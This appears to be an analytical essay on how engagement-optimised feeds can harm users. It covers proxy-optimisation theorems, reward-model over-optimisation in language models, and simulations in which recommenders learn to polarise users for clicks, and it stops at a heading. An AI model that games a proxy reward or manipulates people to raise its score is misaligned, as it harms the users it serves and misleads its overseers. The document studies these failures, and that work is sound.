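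A post's pull can raise engagement without harming the user. Suppose that pull were unrelated to value and that watching a post took nothing away from the user. If the errors in engagement as a measure of value were normally distributed, a feed that chose the posts with the highest engagement would still choose posts of above-average value. The pull does harm when it takes up time that the person had a better use for or displaces better posts.

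*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how a proxy can look good and still lead to the worst option. The example is about AI-written text, but the arithmetic applies equally to posts. Suppose that 49% of posts are worth 0.9 to the reader, another 49% are worth 0.6, and the remaining 2% are worth 0.4. The proxy is 60% value and 40% an irrelevant feature. To complete the example, suppose that only the rare posts have that feature, at full strength. The proxy scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the least valuable posts score highest.

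Across the whole pool, proxy and value have a correlation of about 0.82, which most analysts would consider strong. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.) A feed that shows posts at random gives readers an average value of 0.74. The feed can favour high scores by multiplying each type's share by exp(score/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. At λ = 0.1 the average value rises to 0.82, mainly because good posts replace mediocre ones. At λ = 0.02 the rare posts fill 86% of the feed and the average value falls to 0.47. A company that tested only λ = 0.1 would have good evidence that its proxy worked.

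### Leaving something out of the proxy

A proxy can also fail because it omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this and illustrate it with a feed. The feed's designer cares about four attributes, and utility is the sum of them: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Screen space and users' attention are limited, which the example models by capping the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. The designer can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so the proxy is the sum of those two.

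The feed starts in chronological or random order, with high diversity and well-being. The path below shows one way it could then change, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Utility | Utility without revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 5, 7 | 6 | 18 | 17 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 7.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises from 18 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. Utility rises at first because each quantity uses capacity in proportion to its square. When revenue is 1 and well-being is 7, giving up a little well-being frees enough capacity for about seven times as much revenue. Once all four quantities are at 5, the exchange is one for one, and every further trade lowers utility.

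The last column leaves revenue out of the sum because users don't share in it. Their part of the utility falls from the start, even while the designer's total is rising. A company can truthfully report that optimisation improved the overall result even when it left users worse off.

The general theorem covers any number of attributes. Each one adds to utility, each one uses up some of a limited capacity, and the proxy increases with some attributes but ignores at least one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the optimisation settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of them were any higher, the system could lower it and spend the freed capacity on something in the proxy. They then show that utility ends up below any level one cares to name, provided that two conditions hold:

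1. The possible states in which utility stays above any given level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if utility and cost are each sums of separate terms, the cost of adding to an attribute never shrinks to nothing, and the gain per unit of cost dwindles towards zero as the attribute grows.
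2. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, one can construct a proxy and a path along which the system optimises the proxy fully without permanently lowering utility. The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the system pursues it to the limit.

With the floors at zero, the loss in the feed example is limited, because utility can't end below 14.1. A feed that started with a utility of 12 would gain. Adding attributes to the proxy also raises the utility reached when it is optimised to the limit, from 10 with one attribute to 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. The result with three is still slightly below the starting point of 18, so adding attributes can reduce the loss without eliminating it.

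Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. The first is to forbid the system to change anything the proxy omits, so that any gain in a properly built proxy is a real gain. The second is to keep updating the proxy. If the system doesn't waste capacity, a person can choose the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use, let the system improve those for a while, then choose again. Utility rises each round as long as the person intervenes before the system has moved too far.

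Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. At each step, the person picks the attributes that give the most and the least per unit of capacity, holds the others fixed, and lets the system reallocate capacity between the two. In the feed example, these are revenue and well-being, which together use 50 of the 100 units of capacity. The best split is 25 units each, which moves the feed from (1, 5, 5, 7) to (5, 5, 5, 5) in a single step.

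Companies revise their formulas, as Facebook did when it cut the weight on reshares, but it is hard to know which revision to make. The person in the example has to know that well-being is at 7 and revenue at 1, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure.

This theorem does not depend on psychological weakness, so a feed could gradually reduce diversity in the same way for users with perfect self-control. The theorem therefore supports the claim that optimising for engagement can harm people, but not the more specific claim that it does so by exploiting their weaknesses.

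### When the largest errors take over

The harm done by a proxy's error depends a good deal on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies this with a simple model in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. An optimiser keeps only the options that score highest on the proxy, say the top 10% or 1%, and the paper examines what happens to the goal as that fraction shrinks.

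If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare. An outstanding score then probably reflects some real merit, so stricter selection keeps improving the goal. Huge values are far more common in distributions with "heavy tails", such as a power law, where the chance of exceeding a value falls only as some power of that value. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal can't exceed some maximum, a sufficiently extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. Options selected for such scores end up no better on average than options chosen at random.

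| Goal | Error | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of the goal | The goal keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | The goal rises, then falls back to its original average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | The measure remains an excellent guide |
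| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail, independent | Among top scorers, a higher score goes with a lower goal |
| Exponential | Power law, larger when the goal is low | The goal falls towards its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it is harmful. A follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), adds a "benign" version, in which the measure and the goal become uncorrelated among the top scorers but the goal keeps rising, as happens with normally distributed errors. It also reserves "strong" for cases where the goal approaches its minimum. A bounded goal with an independent power-law error is therefore strong under the older definition but only weak under the newer one.

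El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when a measure has heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting much less than the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows 20 posts out of 2,000 candidates is selecting the top 1%. If engagement has heavy-tailed errors as a measure of benefit, no realistic correlation between the two would make such selection safe by this rule.

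Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. This suits feeds better, since the content that is hardest to put down may also be among the least worthwhile. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, they find that the goal keeps rising, as it does under independence. In their other case, shown in the last row of the table, the goal collapses, and it collapses faster when the error has a thinner tail. Thick tails alone are therefore not a reliable warning sign, and how errors coincide with bad outcomes can matter more.

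El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender. The user's taste drifts towards whatever the recommender has shown, and satisfaction depends on how closely each item matches the user's current taste. In testing, they assumed the user's original taste carried as much weight as 50 past recommendations, when the true figure was 5. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the highest test score, 61,099, scored only 986 with the true user, while the best available version would have scored 56,539. They don't treat this as strong evidence about real products. The simulation also measures satisfaction with a taste that the recommender has changed, so it doesn't show whether the person would have welcomed the change.

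### Over-optimisation in experiments

Developers of language models have measured this kind of failure. They often train a "reward model" on people's choices between pairs of answers, to predict which answer a person would prefer, and then tune the language model to score highly on it. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement. Checking the tuned model's answers with real people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a large reward model in place of people. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to predict which answers the gold model would score higher, and used these as proxies.

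They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, repeated training shifts the language model towards answers that the proxy scores highly. Both methods first raised the gold score and then lowered it, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the distance between the optimised model and the original one (the square root of a standard statistical measure called KL divergence), they found that these formulas fitted the gains in gold score well:

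best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still predicted well when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. Because ordinary random error can't produce a decline, they attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

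More recent experiments have found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that tune a model on people's choices without training a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for models that are rewarded for satisfying a written checklist. On medical questions, the independent score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the checklist score kept rising to 72%.

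Better data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger gold model. They conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the optimised model may move from the original, measured by KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40%. The formula also implies that a developer should allow more optimisation only in proportion to the logarithm of the data.

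Another remedy is to collect fresh judgements during optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work in which Wolf and co-authors also found diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

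The survey calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that choose among finished answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more cautious, citing an analysis by Khalaf and co-authors in which true quality may improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. An imperfect proxy need not fail. For example, a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly, so no amount of optimisation will do any damage.

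These experiments apply only partly to feeds, because a feed has two gaps where a reward model experiment has one. The engagement that the system predicts can differ from the engagement it gets, and engagement can differ from benefit. Feeds continually close the first gap by retraining on whether users click, which is known within moments, but more click data doesn't close the second. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, which did not cover cases where people's recorded choices differ from what they really want. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

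### Whether the loss is inevitable

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) make one of the stronger cases that a proxy inevitably diverges from its goal when optimised. They write about general-purpose AI systems, but the argument would also apply to feeds. Human preferences have many dimensions, and a proxy leaves most of them unconstrained, so a very large error could appear along any of those. Nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so nobody can work out how the errors are distributed or where optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a "plausible default" and that developers should set a limit on optimisation in advance. They acknowledge that the underlying theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

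Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion for extremely capable AI agents. Under their conditions, an agent that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. The conditions for catastrophe are much less likely to hold for a feed, which selects posts and screen layouts, than for agents that can rearrange large parts of the world.

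No general theorem supports the strong claim that optimising a proxy like engagement hard enough always leads to exploitation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the mechanisms that separate a proxy from its goal don't make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce performance. For example, performance need not fall when the proxy's errors are normally distributed, or when the proxy ranks options correctly even though all its values are wrong. Where theorems do predict a loss, it may occur only at a level of optimisation that no company reaches.

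Aouad and colleagues cite a result by Skalse and co-authors that comes closer to the strong reading. Apart from trivial cases, the only proxy that nobody can exploit is one that ranks every possible policy in the same order as the true goal. Engagement doesn't meet that standard. The result means that some harmful way of raising engagement exists, but not that a particular feed, with its own content and rules, will raise engagement that way.

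Applying these results to a real feed requires facts beyond the mathematics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies if the feed has used up its capacity, so that more engagement requires less of something else. A company that is still removing spam or fixing slow video may be able to raise engagement and benefit together for years. To apply the results on tails, one must know how benefit and engagement vary together among the highest-scoring posts. Surveys could help, but they reach few users and the most extreme cases are rare, so there will be the least data on the cases that matter most. Calling a loss exploitation would also require evidence that the extra engagement came from behaviour that people would disown on reflection, since a feed can also harm its users just by leaving something out.

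Maier and colleagues are probably right that nobody can calculate the turning point beforehand, but a company can still look for it while it optimises. It could keep a random group of users on a less heavily optimised version of the feed for several months, then ask them and the other users whether they were glad of the time they spent there. If the group on the less optimised version used the app less but valued it more, the company has optimised its usual feed too far.

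## How a learning system finds weaknesses that nobody described to it

If tired people find it hard to stop watching quarrels, a feed can come to use that weakness in at least three ways without anyone having identified it. A model that predicts what people will do reproduces whatever drives their behaviour, including weaknesses. A company that tests product changes and keeps those that raise engagement will keep some that work through a weakness. A system rewarded for engagement over many steps can increase its reward by changing the user. These three routes (prediction, selection and planning) work under different conditions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

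### Prediction

A ranking model learns from records that show which clips the teacher watched but not why. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for their values and then optimise for them. If the teacher watches more clips with raised voices late at night, the model will learn that pattern and rank such clips higher at that time.

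Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this route using prejudice, which is easier to measure than trouble putting a phone down. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group more in snap judgements than in considered ones. A model trained on snap judgements should therefore favour a user's own group more than the user would on reflection. In their formal version, the chance of a click is

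P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b·g)))

where u is the post's value to the user, g is 1 if someone from another group posted it and 0 otherwise, and b is the strength of the bias, which is larger when people act quickly. Take a post with u = 1, and suppose that b is 0.1 for a careful user and 0.4 for a hurried one. A post from the user's own group gets a click 73% of the time. An equally valuable post from another group gets one 71% of the time from the careful user and 65% from the hurried one. A system that ranks by clicks will put the second post lower in both cases, and the hurried data give it more reason to.

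In the laboratory version, participants chose four films from a list of 42 and received a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a real review under an invented name that suggested a race and a gender. Agan and colleagues assigned the names at random, so the names carried no information about the films. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. Others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking model on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. They used both models to rank films for the same people, whose choices had not been used to train either model. "Own group" in the table means the same race or gender as the participant.

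| Participants | Time allowed | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 981 people, racially mixed | 15 minutes | about 1 percentage point, possibly chance | about 1 place |
| 981 people, racially mixed | 5 minutes | about 3 points | 2.7 places |
| 753 white men | 15 minutes | 0.8 points, possibly chance | 1.9 places |
| 753 white men | 5 minutes | 0.5 points, possibly chance | 3.3 places |

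The mixed group behaved as the theory predicts. The white men's results are harder to interpret, because haste made no detectable difference to their choices, yet the models trained on those choices favoured the men's own group. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages over many similar choices, which removes much of the noise, and that ranking then turns a small difference in predicted clicks into a difference of whole places on a list. This shows how a ranking can be slanted when the choices behind it look fair, but not that the men were prejudiced. A model that had picked up a chance difference in its training data would also rank one group consistently lower, and a test that treats the trained model as fixed can't distinguish prejudice from chance.

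Either way, a slanted ranking affects what people choose. In a third experiment, 757 white men chose films under time pressure. Some saw the films in random order, and the own-group advantage in their choices was less than one percentage point. Others saw them ranked by a model trained on the earlier hurried choices. It placed own-group recommendations about eight places higher than the rest, roughly the same boost it gave to films in a person's favourite genre. In this group, the own-group advantage was about four points. Training the next model on those choices would make it more slanted still.

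Agan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They compared News Feed, where people scroll and react quickly, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users reported putting more thought into adding a friend than into reacting to a post. For the audit, 662 American users shared their screens on video calls while an interviewer went through the first 60 posts in their News Feed. Users rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person, and the interviewer noted the poster's apparent race. Of these users, 436 also went through 60 friend suggestions and rated how familiar each person was.

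Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those from people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average, with a standard error of 0.21. Preference alone would move a post that far only if the user wanted to see it about 0.7 standard deviations more. Users' own ratings barely differed by race. In People You May Know, the estimate was 0.24 places lower for people of the user's own race, which could easily be chance, and the data rule out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.19 places. A repeat with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, found an own-group advantage of 1.11 places in News Feed (standard error 0.40). It found no detectable advantage in friend suggestions, though the sample was too small to exclude a difference of up to 0.84 places.

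Participants may have hidden their prejudices when they rated posts, though none of the 50 whom Agan and colleagues asked about the study's purpose mentioned race, and keeping the ratings balanced across dozens of posts would have taken some effort. The effect also remained when Agan and colleagues left out posts by family members. A more serious difficulty is that News Feed and People You May Know differ in many ways besides the speed of users' decisions. News Feed ranks posts by existing connections, while People You May Know ranks possible friends, and Agan and colleagues asked about desire for the first and familiarity for the second. They acknowledge that the audit doesn't isolate haste as the cause, and that they don't know how Facebook's algorithms work inside. The laboratory test isolates haste but showed an effect on people's choices in only one of two samples. Together, the audit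 and the laboratory test make a good case that rankings trained on quick behaviour can carry biases that users don't report having. It is a reasonable inference, but only an inference, that a feed picks up trouble with stopping in the same way. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which describes a study of 715 X users, reports that users' stated values also diverge from what feeds promote.

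A model can reproduce a weakness in its predictions even if it looks only at the next click. It needs many recorded actions, some feature that correlates with the weakness, such as the hour or the format, and a pool of content that includes things people with the weakness respond to. A feed of only friends' holiday photographs, for example, would not reveal that a user is drawn to quarrels. Models also pool data across people, so a user who lacks a given weakness can still get a feed shaped by those who have it.

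Learning from behaviour fails when people act deliberately or with the algorithm in mind. CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of a Spotify listener who skips songs they like to avoid getting too many similar ones. A recommender can also treat a passing influence as a lasting taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign prompted and reallocated users' feeds among categories, and engagement was still higher after the campaign ended. The paper treats this as a possible way to discover tastes that people already had, so the lasting change may have been welcome, but the recommender would have learned an unwelcome change just as readily.

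### Selection

Prediction works with existing content and screen layouts, while product tests can change both. A company can act on an A/B test result without any theory of why the metric rose. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that platforms run large numbers of experiments and that many users still seem to regret the time they spend there.

Small changes to a recommendation algorithm add up. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes how Netflix tested each change to its personalisation algorithms separately, then measured all of them together in an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Recommendations account for about 80% of viewing hours on the service, so these changes affect most of what people watch. The procedure would work equally well whether a change exploited a psychological weakness or made a real improvement.

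Which one it finds depends on what the company tries. Suppose that each proposed change affects engagement partly by making the product better and partly by making it harder to leave, and that the two effects are independent and normally distributed across proposals. Among the changes that pass the test, the average share of the gain that comes from making the product harder to leave is

Var(pull) / (Var(benefit) + Var(pull))

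If the standard deviation of pull across proposals is twice that of benefit, then 80% of the gain comes from pull. This may well be true for a team that works on notifications, autoplay and the layout of the exit button, but probably not for one that works on search quality.

Users still gain a little in this example, because the other 20% is real improvement. They can lose if changes that increase pull tend to reduce benefit. With the same spreads, the average successful change leaves users worse off if the correlation between pull and benefit is below −0.5. In both cases, the company sees only a series of successful tests. Nobody outside a company knows these spreads or the correlation, and most companies probably don't either, since measuring them would require a separate estimate of benefit for every test.

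Selecting changes by testing them requires many users. A standard rule of thumb is that a test needs about 16 × (σ/Δ)² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size Δ in a metric with standard deviation σ. If the standard deviation of watch time equals its mean, detecting a 1% rise takes 160,000 people per group, and detecting a 0.1% rise takes 16 million. Large platforms have that many users. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, ran a two-month test in 2025 with around 12 million users per group. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that ranking images partly by whether people would come back to them raised the number of active users by about 0.1%. A local news site could never detect an effect that small, so it could find only weaknesses with larger effects.

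The search also covers only the variants that people propose, unless software generates them. Each test detects only effects that appear while it runs, so selection is worst at finding effects that take months to build up, such as habits, unless the company keeps long-running comparison groups.

### Planning

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that feeds get the most clicks by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In his later BBC Reith Lectures, quoted in Computing's *Social media*, he said the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", meaning the user's mind.

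This requires something that neither prediction nor selection does: accepting fewer clicks now in return for more later. Reinforcement learning can produce that behaviour, because it trains a system to choose the actions that bring the most reward over a series of steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the incentive as a causal chain:

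recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → reward

If recommendations can change opinions, and some changes lead to more clicks, then the system has an incentive to cause those changes. It can learn to do this from clicks alone, without a record of anyone's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". They distinguish systems that could learn user tampering from systems that do. A system exploits user tampering if it recommends something that the same training would not have led it to recommend if recommendations didn't affect people's preferences.

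Sacrificing early clicks can increase the total if enough recommendations remain. Suppose that a left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and that each right-wing article shown makes the reader angrier, raising the chance of a click on left-wing articles by 3 percentage points. A system with 30 recommendations gets 12 clicks on average if it shows only left-wing articles. If it shows 10 right-wing articles first, it averages one click from those and 20 × 0.7 = 14 from the rest, or 15 in total. With 11 or fewer recommendations, provoking the reader doesn't increase the average total. A system that considers only the next click would never show a right-wing article, because this reader is always more likely to click on a left-wing one.

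Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated much the same situation. Their recommender chose among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources over 30 steps, for five types of user who became more partisan when they saw the other side's articles. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side a left- or right-wing user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed that user the opposing side's articles, even though the user was unlikely to click, and in the second half it showed articles from the user's own side. It did not use this strategy on centrists, since there was nothing to gain by provoking them. It also used the strategy on types of user absent from its training.

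In the simulation, a company would have given up little by avoiding tampering. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best, collected similar rewards without a strategy of provocation. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it more worrying that the system learned the tampering strategy again each time it was retrained. They built the polarising effect into their simulated users by hand, and they say the simulation reveals little about how tampering would look on a real platform.

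Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked how far such a system would move people's tastes. Their simulation assumes, adapting work in economics, that users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Simulated users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, which makes them easier to serve. The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

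| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system produced the most engagement and pushed users into a narrow range of tastes, where they chose things they would earlier have scored at about zero. The system that looked one step ahead moved users in the same direction, though less far. Removing the incentive to change people therefore doesn't stop a feed from changing them. The penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the incentive would be visible, and they state that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

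Critics of Russell's claim object that many working feeds rank items by the user's likely next action. X's published system, for example, contains no term for what the user will be like next month. Changing a person's politics is also slow and uncertain. Any gain in predictability could be too small to distinguish from random variation, and a system can usually do better by finding something the person already wants to click.

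The objection about the next action is weaker than it looks, because a model that optimises only the next action can be part of a larger process that optimises over a longer period. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they will later receive. A news recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its readers. It can also become more accurate if its readers become easier to predict, either because their interests change or because the less predictable ones leave. A model trained only on its immediate score normally learns nothing about this second possibility. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't.

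Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. A learner that considers only the current turn should never cooperate, and ordinary learners didn't. The researchers then trained many such learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners now often cooperated, although each was still training only on its immediate score. Those that happened to cooperate had more points by the time of the comparison, so they were kept. In a simulated news service, the same procedure produced more accurate recommenders but also larger changes in readers' interests and in who kept reading. These larger changes appeared only among models with accuracy above about 60%. Moving each learner to a different environment at every step, so that it never benefited from its own earlier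 actions, solved the problem in the game but didn't work well in the news service.

A company that tests several next-click rankers and keeps whichever retains the most users after a month is running a similar procedure. The effect is likely to be much weaker, because the company compares only a handful of versions, while Krueger and colleagues' procedure repeatedly compared many. Still, the company's process may reward changing users even if the ranker predicts only the next action.

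Companies have also been moving away from ranking items by the user's next action alone. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a live test with 40 million users of a video platform, which compared a system that planned across a whole session with one that chose the best immediate option. The planning system raised the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, trained a system on the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In live streaming, where viewers buy gifts for performers, revenue rose by 38.64% in a test on more than 20 million users. In the short-video feed, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through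 Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has tested training rewards based on what users do later.

These tests show that planning ahead improves the reported measures, but not how. A system that looks several videos ahead might learn to provoke people, or it might learn that a good introduction to a subject makes the next five videos more interesting. We can't tell which happened from these measures, because they all count use. *RecoMind* calls its gains evidence of "user engagement and satisfaction", but Kleinberg's model predicts that people also watch more videos when the content is moreish. The gift revenue is ambiguous too, since a viewer may be glad to support a performer or may regret the bill.

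Planning is the most demanding route because the system needs records that follow the same people long enough to connect a recommendation with its later effects. Those effects must be distinguishable from the effects of everything else that happens to a person in the meantime, and the content must be varied enough to move people in different directions. These conditions are far easier to meet over a half-hour session than over a year of changes in someone's political views. A planning system could plausibly learn that two quarrels in a row keep the teacher watching for another twenty minutes. Russell's larger claim, that feeds have learned to make people extreme because extreme people are predictable, is supported by a theoretical incentive and a set of simulations designed to reveal it, but no field study has shown a deployed feed doing this.

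### Manipulation without a manipulator

Exploitation can happen in any of these ways, but manipulation is a more serious charge. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four things to look for: an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm.

A ranking model has no wishes, so it is hard to say what it intends. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) endorses a definition that doesn't require wishes, under which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. A next-click model that shows the teacher quarrels doesn't meet this definition. It would show the same clips if they had no effect on the teacher beyond the next view, so its influence is incidental. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender does meet it, because it gives up clicks to make a user more partisan and would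 behave differently if users' opinions were fixed. Their definition of exploited tampering also works as a practical test of intent, but applying it to a real feed would require a simulation of users good enough to retrain the feed in.

Covertness is a less useful test for manipulation. Feeds are often covert, since most users can't see why a post has reached them, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* points out that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when everyone involved knows what is going on. An app that openly pleads with people not to leave would be a similar case.

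The intent may also belong to the company. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, or effects that somebody could have foreseen, as the law does with negligence. The last option suits selection best. A company that launches a change because watch time went up may have no idea that it worked by keeping people who wanted to leave. If a survey later reveals this and the company keeps the change, "manipulation" becomes a fair description, even though the code is the same.

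Harm is hardest to judge when the system has changed the person who would have to judge it. Someone whom a feed has made more partisan may sincerely approve of the change, but so may someone who came to love opera through a feed, so asking them afterwards doesn't show which change was harmful. Carroll and colleagues' comparison with random recommendations doesn't depend on the altered taste, but it would also count the love of opera as a deviation, and they accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes. Krueger and colleagues make a related point about systems that change their own data. A collision alarm that works well causes fewer collisions, and nobody would call that tampering with drivers.

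## How much social media use people do not want

The two-self model explains how a feed can keep people using it past the point where they want to stop, but it doesn't show how much time they lose that way. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, run between March and July 2020. It estimates that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems. The paper defines a self-control problem as using an app more than one would have chosen in advance, so it judges people's later use by their earlier choice.

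### Paying people to cut back, and letting them limit themselves

The researchers recruited people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that did not reveal the topic. Participants installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded every five seconds which app was open. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all of which participants had described as especially tempting. At the start, the average participant spent 333 minutes a day on the phone, including 153 minutes on these six.

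For three weeks, a randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, up to $150. They used the six apps 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a drop of 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used them 19 minutes a day less, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This persistence is a sign of habit formation.

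Just before the payments began, participants predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, and they got the size of the effect about right. But they hardly acted on this. They had heard about the payments three weeks ahead, and someone who took the habit into account would have started cutting down right away to make the paid reduction easier. The researchers calculate that such a person would have used the apps 16 minutes a day less during the wait. Participants' actual reduction in the second half of the wait was about 2 minutes a day, which could be chance.

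Separately, 60% of participants got a feature that let them set a daily time limit for each app. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some people could extend their time at once, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% set limits strict enough to matter at some point, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The limits would have cut use across all apps by 53 minutes a day if people hadn't kept extending them.

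The researchers also asked people to choose between keeping the feature for three more weeks and various sums of money. A few participants, picked at random, got what they chose. On average people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature, and 58% would give up something. Bernheim and Rangel's objection to giving plans priority applies here too.

The limits led participants to spend 12 more minutes a day on other apps, so their total phone time fell by only about 10 minutes. They also reported spending about 4 more minutes a day using the same six services on other devices. The payments caused no detectable shift to other apps, and the researchers don't know why the two treatments differed.

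### From 16% to 31%

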